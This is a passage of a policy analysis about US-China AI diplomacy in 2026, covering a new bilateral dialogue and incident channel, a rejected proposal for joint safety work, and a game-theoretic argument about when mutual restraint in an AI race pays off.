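September also brought an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. Yicai Global's 2 November commentary, *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, describes the talks as the first between the two governments on AI. It says the governments have made them a formal bilateral mechanism, which is more progress than people had expected.

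An incident channel could help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, which was the central difficulty in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. It would do much less to reveal a secret training run, since a state planning a breakout would not report it. Regular talks could make each side more confident that the other takes the danger seriously, but they do not reduce the prize for winning.

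In early October, Trump rejected joint safety work with China. Joint work could have given both governments the same evidence about the danger, so the rejection makes it harder for their estimates to converge. It may also have made Beijing less confident that Washington would slow down. In the worked example, that loss of confidence would matter a great deal if both governments thought disaster was 50% likely, because restraint is then worthwhile only for a government more than 50% confident that the other will slow down. It would matter less if they thought disaster was 60% likely, because Beijing could then lose a good deal of confidence and still prefer to hold back.

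A statement on military AI followed in November. Military AI commitments support restraint most when they protect each side's ability to retaliate, because winning is worth less if the loser can still retaliate. They do little to slow private companies' development of frontier models, and the White House Accord does not limit the speed of that development either.

The two governments can count on only a short period of calm in their wider relationship. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that the September summit extended their trade truce by two months. Frequent renewals could work like small steps, since each side can respond soon if the other breaks its word. But they also make it easier for a tariff dispute to interrupt AI talks.

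In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would make refusal less attractive to Beijing. But it could also convince Chinese officials that Washington wanted to make its lead permanent, unless the proposed limits gave China a believable way to remain secure.
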